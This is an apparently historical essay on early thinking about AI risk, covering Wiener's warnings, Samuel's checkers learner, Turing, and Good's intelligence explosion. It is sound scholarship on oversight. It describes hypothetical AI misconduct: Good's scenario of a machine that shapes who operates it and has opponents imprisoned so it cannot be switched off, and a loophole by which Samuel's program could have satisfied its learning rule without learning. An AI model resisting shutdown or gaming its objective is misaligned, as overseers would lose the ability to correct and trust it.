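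Wiener also thought that the people who wrote the rules might have reasons to get them wrong. Those who predicted the least damage from nuclear war could present themselves as patriots. If such a war made no military sense, the army and navy would lose much of their purpose, and the missile companies would lose their ideal market. A war game can leave out the destruction of cities because somebody prefers not to count it. In the 1961 edition, Wiener wrote that people can talk themselves into calling destruction victory, but cannot expect a machine to share such "emotional compromises".

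Wiener gave no direct evidence that either superpower was planning to use machines in this way. In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said he had no doubt that people were considering it and trying to program computers for nuclear war. His reason was that the ideas were current. He wanted machines to forecast what would happen if someone pushed the button in various circumstances, and to warn people when not to push it. People would still decide whether to attack, but this would not entirely remove the problem of literal-mindedness, since somebody would still have to choose which consequences the machine should forecast.

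A machine can learn only if it can tell better results from worse. In checkers, the winner is clear. Wiener contrasted this with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the hoops walk about and the Queen keeps changing the rules, so no player could learn a successful policy. Many human purposes are more like that match than like checkers. Anyone who wants a machine to learn such a purpose has to supply a definite test of success, and the test may capture only the part that is easy to measure.

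### Intelligence and subservience

The 1960 article also contains an argument that does not depend on speed. Wiener wrote that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener asked how often a clever Greek philosopher must have controlled his less intelligent Roman owner instead of obeying him. He thought that as machines become more capable, Butler's picture of machines dominating people comes closer.

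Wiener named no such philosopher, and his conclusion does not follow from intelligence alone. A slave has desires of his own and a reason to use his intelligence against his master. Wiener had earlier denied that machines have an independent will, and he gave no reason here why greater capability would give them one. People can also be both clever and loyal, as a good lawyer is when acting for a client.

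The argument works better if domination means the master depends on the slave's judgement. A Roman who cannot follow his slave's reasoning must either ignore the advice or accept it on trust. If he always accepts it, even a devoted slave is making the decisions. An owner could depend on a machine in the same way without the machine wanting anything. This dependence can also be partial, because an owner who understands half of the reasoning can still check half of the advice.

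The slave paradox needs an intelligent machine, but most of Wiener's argument does not:

| Claim | Does it need an intelligent machine? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outpace people | No | A car can hit a wall before its driver reacts |
| Understanding may come too late | No | A complicated machine can be hard to follow without being clever |
| Late criticism cannot prevent harm | No | This holds for any irreversible harm |
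| People need information as well as a switch | No | This holds for any controller |
| Designers lose track of the machine's decisions | Partly | The machine must learn, but perhaps only how to play one game |
| Machines pursue the purpose as stated | No | The bottle factory only has to make bottles |
| Full intelligence rules out full subservience | Yes | The owner must be unable to check the machine's judgement |

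This independence mattered because Wiener did not expect machines to match people soon. He estimated in *God and Golem* that a computer with powers comparable to the brain's would fill a fair-sized office building, if not a skyscraper. He thought the brain's chief advantage was its ability to work with vague ideas, such as those in poems and novels, which a computer would have to reject as formless. When U.S. News & World Report asked whether machines might learn more than people, he said not for a long time, if ever.

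### Feedback through people

*God and Golem* repeats much of the 1960 argument and extends it to machines that are not especially fast. Wiener observed that people usually pursue a wish in stages. The feedback passes through a person, who compares each intermediate result with what they expected and can turn back if they dislike where things are heading. The danger is much greater if engineers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal. A slow machine can then be as dangerous as a fast one. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over if it headed for a tree.

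When the owner of a thermostat moves it away from the stove, his judgement forms a second feedback loop around the device's own. Wiener objected to machines that leave no room for this second loop. Their designers have to foresee every step, instead of looking some way ahead and dealing with new difficulties as they come up. The handle in the car keeps the second loop, but it works only if the passenger has time to use it, and a tenth of a second before the car hits a tree is too late.

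Wiener proposed designing people into the system. His main example was machine translation, which both the United States and Russia wanted because each needed to know what the other was saying. He suggested a test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine translates it back. A person who knows English must then judge whether the result is recognisably equivalent to the original, because Wiener did not believe linguists could write rules that would let a machine do this. So he wanted an expert translator to criticise the machine's work and teach it through exercises, as a schoolteacher does. The machine could offer many versions of each sentence, so that the translator could make corrections without waiting for a finished text.

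Wiener made the same argument more forcefully about medical diagnosis. A machine could pick out facts for the doctor to use, but one that completed the diagnosis alone, by a fixed policy, would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths". A system that relies on a human critic can work no faster than that person, so an owner who bought the machine for its speed has a reason to remove the critic. Wiener allowed that a translating machine might eventually learn enough to work without people, "except perhaps for a refresher course now and then", but he did not say how anyone would know when it had.

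Another reason to keep people involved is that purposes go out of date. When hunger was the great threat and many children died, it made sense to tell people to be fruitful and multiply. By 1964 Wiener regarded overpopulation as the most serious danger facing humanity. A machine built to pursue the older aim could have had exactly the purpose its makers wanted and still have become harmful later. This weakens the second safeguard that the 1960 article seemed to offer, because getting the purpose right at the start is not enough for a machine that runs for generations. Wiener wrote that "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly", meaning that earlier generations could not pursue badly chosen aims far enough to suffer the worst results.

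### Fail-safe devices

The usual engineering answer to dangerous machines was the fail-safe device, which makes a machine fail harmlessly. If a pump has to break down, for example, it should empty itself of water rather than explode. The idea was fashionable as a protection against accidental nuclear war, and the 1964 film *Fail-Safe* was named after it. Hong counts the film among the decade's frightening portrayals of people and their new technologies.

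Wiener accepted fail-safe devices for dangers that engineers already understand. The designer of a pump knows that pressure can burst it and can arrange for the water to escape. But he cannot arrange a harmless outcome for a danger nobody has recognised, and Wiener thought that a remote threat to the whole human race might go unrecognised until it arrived. He concluded that fail-safe devices may be necessary but are never a sufficient precaution.

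Wiener's examples support a stronger objection than the one he made. A fail-safe device acts when a machine breaks down. It would detect no fault in the bottle factory or in a machine that wins a war on points, because both are doing what their programs require.

Some safeguards are less specific than the pump's. A limit on the number of bottles in the warehouse would stop the factory whatever caused the surplus, and a power switch works even against dangers nobody has foreseen. Wiener's argument does not show that such general measures are useless, but somebody still has to think of limiting the stock or notice in time that the power should be cut.

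### The gadget worshiper

Wiener's conclusion in 1960 applied to people who use a machine that they cannot stop in time. In *God and Golem* he explained why someone would do so by describing the gadget worshiper, a type he claimed to have met under capitalism and expected to exist under communism as well. This man is impatient with human beings because they are undependable. He chooses meek subordinates who never question him, and he is delighted that a machine is faster, makes no personal demands and never talks back.

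His other motive is to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving it to something else. Wiener compared this to castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat, and to the blank cartridges that let each member of a firing squad believe he may not have fired a fatal shot. He expected the official who pushes the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way. A machine suits this purpose because people presume it to be objective and cannot fully understand it. Wiener admitted that the motive is hard to prove in any one case.

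In his slave paradox of 1960, Wiener warned that an intelligent slave might come to control his master. In his 1964 discussion of the gadget worshiper, he complained about the opposite kind of slave, who will never reprove his master "even to the extent of a questioning glance". A human subordinate may object to a disastrous order, but a completely obedient machine will not, so the person who gives the order loses that check.

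In the interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener blamed people even more firmly. He called the idea of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to the machine out of laziness or cowardice. If machines turned out to be smarter than people, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination. This fits the 1960 argument, in which machines need no hostile intention to cause harm. But it suggests that the remedy is better character, and the owner of the bottle factory could be brave and hard-working yet still get his sales figures too late.

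Others soon took up the arguments about timing and responsibility. In *The Man-Computer Relationship* (1962), the electrical engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler began from Wiener's article. According to Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), they argued that computers encourage people to escape from responsibility. People might, for example, let a computer plot the route of a highway from physical measurements and forget to ask whether the road would be ugly. They also feared that military systems would react too quickly for the officers nominally in charge to judge what to do.

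Burck thought the warning was valid but the case for it was one-sided. He said it rested on supposition instead of experience and assumed that people would take the worst possible course. Some computer specialists complained that Johnson and Kobler must think computer owners were stupid or bent on destroying themselves. Burck pointed out that military experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that programming a computer forces people to state their problems more carefully than before. He also expected competition to protect business, because a firm that handed its decisions to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter rivals.

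Wiener, too, thought engineers would have to get used to formulating human purposes as their machines became better able to achieve them. The argument from competition is weaker, because it works only where a firm's mistakes show up in its results early enough to correct. Competition can also discourage human oversight. If two firms make equally good decisions but one waits for a person to approve each decision, the slower firm may lose its customers long before the faster one has an accident.

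## The dispute over whether a machine can escape its maker

Wiener's main evidence that machines could outgrow their programmers was the checkers program Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. In 1960 Wiener wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He added that people who had played against them found them original in both their tactics and how they weighed different considerations. Four months later Samuel replied in the same journal that Wiener was wrong.

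Samuel had worked on machine learning in his spare time for years and knew his checkers program better than anyone. He had described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), and both sides of the dispute can find support in the details.

### How the program chose a move

Checkers, like chess, has too many possible games for any computer to follow them all to the end. Samuel put the number of choices at about 10^40, and calculated that a machine examining three every billionth of a second would need 10^21 centuries. His program usually looked at least three moves ahead, went further if a capture was pending, and then scored the positions it had reached. It took about 30 seconds a move.

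The program worked backwards from the scores of possible positions, on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose one move leads to a score of +9 or −4, depending on the reply, and another leads to +3 or +1. The program plays the second move, since a sensible opponent would answer the first with the reply that scores −4. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

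The score itself was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f compares the two sides on one feature of the board, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each w is the weight the program gives that feature. Samuel set the piece advantage himself, counting a king as one and a half ordinary men, and the program could not alter it. If he had reversed the sign of this term, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. He described the term as one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

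### How it learned

Samuel tried two methods of learning. The simpler one stored positions with their scores and looked them up when they came up again. With about 53,000 positions on tape, the program played like a rather better-than-average novice. The other method, the one Wiener had in mind, changed the weights.

Samuel reasoned that a good score for the present position should match the score the program would reach after looking further ahead. On its next turn, the program compared the score it had given the earlier position with the look-ahead score of the current one, a difference Samuel called delta. If delta was negative, the earlier score had been too optimistic, and the features that had raised it should get less weight.

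Wiener had described a machine that adjusts its weights according to the games it has won and lost. Samuel's program instead adjusted its weights during play, to make its successive scores for board positions agree. This was a different aim from winning, but Samuel expected it to lead to wins.

For each feature the program kept a correlation C between −1 and 1, a record of how often that feature had pointed the same way as delta. It updated the record by the rule

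new C = C + (s − C)/N

where s is +1 if the feature's contribution to the earlier score had the same sign as delta, and −1 if it had the opposite sign. N starts at 16 and rises in steps to 256, so that a single move counts for less as experience builds up. The feature with the highest correlation then receives the maximum weight. If its correlation is between n and n + 1 times that of another feature, the other feature receives the maximum weight divided by 2ⁿ.

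Here is one update with three features and invented numbers. The pieces are level and the maximum weight is 8.

| Feature | Value on the board | Old C | Old weight | New C | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the centre | +2 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.31 | 4 |
| Mobility | −1 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.34 | 8 |
| Advancement | +1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.13 | 2 |

With the old weights the position scores (2 × 8) − (1 × 4) + (1 × 2) = 14. After each side moves, the look-ahead score is only 3, so delta is −11. Control of the centre had helped to raise the score, so its s is −1 and its correlation falls to 0.40 + (−1 − 0.40)/16, or about 0.31. Mobility had lowered the score, so its correlation rises to about 0.34 and it takes over the maximum weight, although nobody has told the program that mobility matters more than the centre. With the new weights the earlier position would have scored 2, much closer to the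 look-ahead score of 3.

Samuel's program gained experience by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over its scoring system. If Alpha failed about three times, the program cut the weight of Alpha's leading feature to zero to get it unstuck. Alpha used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, and swapped those that seemed unimportant for others on the list.

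### What it achieved

Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features, and it had to find the correct signs and weights for those features.

The "sense of direction" fixed a problem in choosing between winning moves. A player with two kings against one can nearly always win, so if a program has stored all such positions, every move still leads to a win. The program then has no basis for choosing the move that makes progress. Samuel solved this by shrinking the score slightly for each further move, so that the program chose moves that won sooner or delayed a loss. Several early attempts to make the program learn had failed because he had not allowed for this properly.

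The program played extremely badly at the start of its first series of 28 games with the weight-changing method. Fairly good amateurs later found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Its weights were unstable, however, and at least 20 different features held the top position at some point. Samuel made several corrections and ran a second series, which went more smoothly. After 13 or 14 games, the program detected that many of the features had started with the wrong sign. After 42 games, it had made 1,039 sets of adjustments, and its heaviest weight belonged to a combination of mobility and control of the centre. It had discarded the simple measure of central control after adjusting it 386 times.

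The program soon had a reputation for playing better than it did. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which draws on a book by Jonathan Schaeffer, describes its 1962 win against Robert Nealey, a blind player. IBM's newsletter called Nealey a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players, but he didn't win the state title until 1966. In the 1962 game he made an elementary mistake, missed a chance to draw when the program blundered too, and lost. He won the return match with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

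In *God and Golem* Wiener suggested that a little more work might bring Samuel's program near master level. This was too hopeful, but his argument required only that a program could beat its own author. Samuel's program did so for some time, though accounts differ on how long. Wiener wrote that Samuel, who was no expert, lost rather consistently for a considerable period and then learned to win again with some instruction and practice. Burck reported in 1964 that the program was consistently beating Samuel.

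### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". He added that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in, except when it malfunctions. Wiener had attributed almost exactly this opinion to the man in the street.

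Samuel argued that the intentions machines seem to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer has laid down. Anyone who disagreed, he wrote, must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines do.

Some of Samuel's colleagues accepted something close to the second alternative. According to Burck, the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that a person is exactly as determinate as a computer, since genes program people at birth and experience programs them after that. Wiener thought the program learned checkers in principle the same way a person does. Samuel's dilemma could therefore persuade only readers who already found both alternatives absurd.

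In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called his subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He gave his reasons in Burck's article. He said his program won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years, and that it used no technique people could not know. He argued that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence the machine is to imitate. He expected programs that would modify their own rules, and even instruct one machine to design a more powerful one. But he thought people would first have to show the machine how, and that the understanding this required would keep them on top.

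The checkers program fits this argument badly. Once the program could beat Samuel, he did not understand checkers better than it did. He had failed to define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use, and he had found some of the program's features more or less by accident. He did understand a method for getting better at checkers, but someone who understands a learning method may know very little about what a machine will learn by it.

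Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Samuel had not changed his mind twenty years later. In his 1981 comments on Wiener's paper about automatic machinery, he wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that it was ironic Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified". Samuel (1981) also told P. R. Masani, the mathematician who had asked for the comments, that it was very difficult to write a satisfactory review when he differed with Wiener so much. In one draft, he accused people who shared Wiener's outlook of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

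As Samuel wrote, computers had done a great deal of good by 1981. But those computers stored and processed information under supervision, so they are a poor test of Wiener's warning about machines that people cannot stop in time. Samuel was also less dismissive in his drafts than in his verdict. In one draft he wrote that the automatic factory was on its way at last and that Wiener's assessment of its effect on society was still valid.

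### Will and foresight

The philosopher Hans Jonas had attacked Wiener on similar ground in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). Wiener and his colleagues had called a machine purposeful if feedback guided it to a target. Jonas replied that they had confused having a purpose with serving one. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship serves the purpose of the people who fired it and has none of its own. An animal has purposes because it has needs and must keep acting to stay alive.

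If Jonas was right, cybernetics fails as a theory of living things, which was a large part of what Wiener wanted it to be. The warning about machines still holds, because a torpedo with no purpose of its own will sink the wrong ship if its mechanism leads it there and nobody can call it back.

The same is true of Samuel's denial that machines have a will. Wiener had also denied this in 1952, and Samuel quoted him with approval in one of his own drafts. Wiener's argument about speed and purpose requires only that the maker cannot foresee, in time to act, what will follow from the goal he has stated.

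Samuel's phrase about what people put into a machine obscures the difference between building something into a program and foreseeing it. Someone who writes a multiplication program has, in a sense, put into it the product of any two twenty-digit numbers, but he does not know those products until the program prints them. In *God and Golem*, Wiener agreed that Samuel had built his program's intelligence into it, but denied that Samuel must have foreseen all its new habits. If he had, Wiener wrote, he would have had no difficulty in defeating his own creation.

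That last step does not follow. Samuel might have known exactly how the program would weigh every position and still have lost, because it could examine far more positions than he could. But Samuel himself explained his loss this way, and his explanation supports Wiener's argument. If a person would take years to work through what the machine does in seconds, he cannot foresee its moves during the game.

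Samuel conceded still more when he wrote of "subsidiary intentions". In his 1959 paper he described the less important features as intermediate goals and said that achieving them suggests the more important features will improve later. He supplied the list, but the program chose which of these goals to pursue, how to rank them by importance, and sometimes whether to seek or avoid a feature. Later writers on AI risk strongly emphasized the goals a machine derives from the one it is given.

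A program may derive such goals by the programmer's own rules and still reach ones he dislikes. Samuel noticed a loophole in his learning rule, which rewarded scores that stayed consistent from one move to the next. The program could have satisfied it perfectly by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and learned nothing about checkers. Samuel closed the loophole by forcing the program to count pieces.

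Samuel found other faults only after running the program. When an opponent played badly, the program credited the wrong features for its improved position. It also rewarded positions that allowed a spectacular move, but not the earlier positions that had set it up. One early version compared a new score with an old one calculated with outdated weights, and its play began to oscillate. Samuel compared this to an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop, the fault that had started Wiener on cybernetics. In each case the machine was following Samuel's rules but producing a result he had not intended.

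Samuel nevertheless had good reason to object to the word "escape". The program could never change its task or use a feature that was not on his list. He could stop it whenever he liked, restore an earlier set of weights, or change its settings by hand. If a training run went wrong, he lost some computer time and tried again. Wiener's claim was more careful than it sounds, since he said only that the maker's control was no longer "completely effective".

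Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly about how far one can generalise from checkers. Samuel had repeatedly seen a learning machine go wrong, and had corrected it each time by what he called quite straightforward procedures. He saw no reason why competent programmers could not keep doing so. Wiener was thinking of a machine that had learned from war games and would then face its first real war, which nobody could replay. Samuel's program shows that a maker can still correct a machine he can no longer predict, but because a game of checkers does no damage, it cannot show what happens when he can do neither.

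One of Samuel's limits, the fixed list of features his program could use, also depended on the kind of machine he chose to build. In 1959 he distinguished two approaches to machine learning. Researchers could reward and punish a randomly connected network until it behaved as they wished, which he thought should lead to general-purpose learning machines but was still far from practical use. Or they could design a program to learn only certain specific things, as he did. He wanted his program to invent its own features but knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. Neural networks, which descend from the first approach and now dominate AI, form their own features during training. Their makers therefore cannot rely on a fixed list as a safeguard, although forming features does not give the networks a will.

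## Turing and Good on machines that surpass their makers

Samuel expected programmers to be able to make one machine design a more powerful one, but he thought people would stay ahead of machines because they would first have to show a machine how to do it. Two British mathematicians had already concluded that people would not stay ahead for long. Alan Turing argued this in 1951, reasoning that machines could learn, and I. J. Good based the same conclusion in 1958 on their ability to design one another.

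### Turing's two talks

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He admitted that the machines of the day supported this belief, since most did one job over and over. He proposed starting with a comparatively simple machine and educating it.

A schoolmaster who knew nothing of the machine's inner workings would teach it through a typewriter. The machine would keep a list of everything typed to it, everything it had replied and every move in its games, with indexes for finding similar situations. When it had to choose, it would look up what it had done in similar situations and how that had turned out. At first it might follow whatever most of these past cases favoured, and later it would investigate its own method of choosing and improve it. The schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure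 and one for pain, to mark outcomes as good or bad. In time the machine would come to treat other conditions as desirable because they had often accompanied pleasure.

People would have some control during this education. If the machine seemed to be working incorrectly, the mechanic who built it could return it to an earlier state, much as Samuel could later restore old weights. Turing also wanted the machine to make some choices at random, and an experimenter could fix a few of these to steer its development.

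Turing asked only at the end what would follow if such machines were possible. He thought intellectuals would be wrong to fear for their jobs, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. The machines would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die and could converse with each other to sharpen their wits, so he concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

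Turing's points about death and conversation support his claim that machines would surpass people. A person spends decades learning and then dies, and the next person has to start again, while a machine could keep what it had learned and pass it on. But these points do not show that machines would take control, and for that step Turing offered only the reference to Butler. The machine in his example has no hands or feet, and he did not discuss what it would seek once it no longer needed a schoolmaster. Wiener's later slave paradox partly explains how machines could gain control, since people might come to depend on advice they could not check.

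On 15 May 1951 the BBC's Third Programme broadcast a talk by Turing, *Can Digital Computers Think?* In it he discussed Ada Lovelace's remark, made a century earlier, that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order, but he denied that they must know what their orders will lead to. Somebody can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. Nine years later, in his reply to Wiener, Samuel treated following people's orders as the same thing as doing what they expect.

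Turing thought many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine simply because they disliked it, and he could see why. Such a machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing mentioned the off switch well before Wiener asked how an owner would know when to use it, but his point was about human pride, and he left open whether the switch would work.

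Turing compared the danger that machines might supersede people to the possibility that pigs or rats might do so. Nobody worries about the animals, because that would take millions of years. The danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote". This is compatible with his claim that machines would soon outstrip people, because he meant soon after they had started to think. Thinking machines would first require a program that nobody yet knew how to write, and a computer with perhaps a hundred times the storage of the one at Manchester.

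### Good's explosion

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the film-maker James Barrat writes that Good and Turing discussed intelligent machines during the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Turing's machines improve by learning and talking. Good added that machines could also improve by building their own successors.

Good described the idea in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory on 17 December 1958. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), deals mostly with the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart. On the last page, Good wrote that once people have a machine that is good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can set it to design an even better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly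 occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

Good wrote that this might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how. A year later Wiener made the choice of a machine's purpose his main subject.

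Good also expected little warning, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". There would then be only a short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a date between about 1972 and 1989.

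The mathematician John von Neumann had used similar language in 1949, in a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the web forum Less Wrong. He described automata that build other automata. Below a critical size they can produce only simpler ones, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. Good's lecture cites a different work by von Neumann, and both men may have borrowed the terms from nuclear physics.

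In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that creatures had human form for only about a million of those years. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop far faster than ever before.

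The last step in this sequence is the most plausible, because Newton's brain was built on much the same plan as anyone else's. The first step is weaker, because the time evolution took to produce an ability does not measure how hard it is to engineer, and engineers may produce abilities in a different order. Samuel's program already played checkers, which no lizard can do, when nobody could build a machine with a lizard's abilities.

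Good also considered several ways in which the explosion might fail. A selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Yudkowsky's later seed AI was also meant to improve itself. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, though Good thought this unlikely. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as firms and countries can when they grow too large. A bracketed editorial comment at the end of the chapter raises the possibility that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

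Good wanted a single machine under United Nations control, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves together. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

### The ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he did not try to guess. The 1958 lecture already contained the idea of the intelligence explosion, though Barrat dates the idea to talks that Good gave shortly before the 1965 paper.

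Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave people far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition.

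Good also used the idea to answer the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. His estimate repeats the assumption behind the baby Newton, that much more ability costs little once a machine has reached the human level, and he had no cost figures to support it.

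The proviso marks a change from 1959, when Good wanted people to give machines the right aim. He now wanted a machine to tell people how to control it. But they must decide whether to trust its advice before they know how to control it. They have less need of the advice if the machine is already docile, and the advice may be a trick if it is not. The advice could still be useful, since people can sometimes check an answer they could not have found themselves. Good was still thinking along these lines in 1982. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he noted that philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, and suggested that people might have to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve them, including the problems of ethics.

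### The off switch and the association

Good gave the dangers more attention in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. In the passages lukeprog reproduces, he argued that this was justified even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, because the repercussions would be enormous, good or bad. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. The first organisation devoted to the problem appeared thirty years after his proposal.

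In the same paper, Good explained why an off switch might fail. A machine that gives advice could recommend that its operators be well paid, and that they be older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the motivation of machines, as they should with politicians.

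Wiener's factory owner learned of the trouble too late to stop his machine. Good's operators have years in which to act, but they fail because the machine influences who is chosen as an operator. Its early recommendations would look like ordinary staffing advice, so nobody would have an obvious reason to refuse them. The story only works if the machine has some reason to avoid being switched off. Good did not give one in these passages, though later writers on AI risk tried to.

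Good also considered a world in which machines had entirely replaced people. If machines cannot be conscious, he thought, their society might be complex and interesting, but it would be pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero. He ranked it above many past human societies, in which a few people had lived in luxury and most in misery, because he judged their value to be negative.

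By 1998 Good had become much more pessimistic. That year the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biographical note. He wrote it in the third person, and nobody read it out at the ceremony. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat. In the note, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings.

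By the time of the note, Good had changed his mind about where an intelligence explosion would lead and about what rival countries would do, though he did not retract the idea itself. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to merge peacefully. Others were less hopeful even in the 1960s. lukeprog quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that major nations would have to hand control to machines or submit to nations that had already done so.

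### Does the explosion follow?

The 1965 argument fits into a few steps:

1. People can build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design one better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same in turn, and so can its successors.
5. No redesign is so much harder than the last that it cancels the gain in designing ability.
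6. So machine intelligence runs away from human intelligence.

The third step is open to question because Good compared his machine with any one person, but a large team working for many years might have built it. A machine can be a better designer than each member of the team and still need a long time to improve on what they did together. Running many copies of the machine, or running it faster, would shorten that time.

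Good left out the fifth step, and the explosion depends on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each redesign doubles a machine's designing ability and the first takes 24 months. If later redesigns are no harder, the second takes 12 months and the third takes 6. If each redesign is twice as hard as the last, the added difficulty cancels the added ability, and every redesign takes 24 months. If each is two and a half times as hard as the last, each takes a quarter longer than the one before.

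| Difficulty compared with the last redesign | Redesign times in months | Time for ten redesigns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 24, 12, 6, 3 ... | Just under 4 years | Explosion |
| 2 times | 24, 24, 24, 24 ... | 20 years | Steady growth |
| 2.5 times | 24, 30, 37.5, 46.9 ... | About 66 years | Slowing growth |

In the first row, the total time never exceeds 24 / (1 − ½) = 48 months, however many redesigns there are. No real process could keep this up, because the twentieth redesign would take about two minutes, and a slower step such as making chips or running experiments would limit the pace long before then. But even a few rounds would change the world quickly. In the last row there is no explosion, even though the machines never stop improving and Good's first four steps are all true.

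The gains from each redesign could also shrink. If successive redesigns raised ability by 100%, 50%, 25% and so on, no machine in the series would ever be five times as able as the first. Yudkowsky later treated Good's argument as a question about how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and called it an open problem.

### Measuring the feedback loop

Economists can now put some numbers on the step missing from Good's argument. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and disagree because it may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input holds research back.

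Cunningham and colleagues' model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to train an AI to a given level. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The model then uses what economists call an elasticity, the percentage by which new improvements arrive faster when efficiency is 1% higher and human effort stays the same. Growth slows down if the elasticity is below 1, stays steady if it is exactly 1, and speeds up without further help if it is above 1, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. Applying the same calculation to designing ability gives elasticities of 2, 1 and about 0.7 for the rows of the table.

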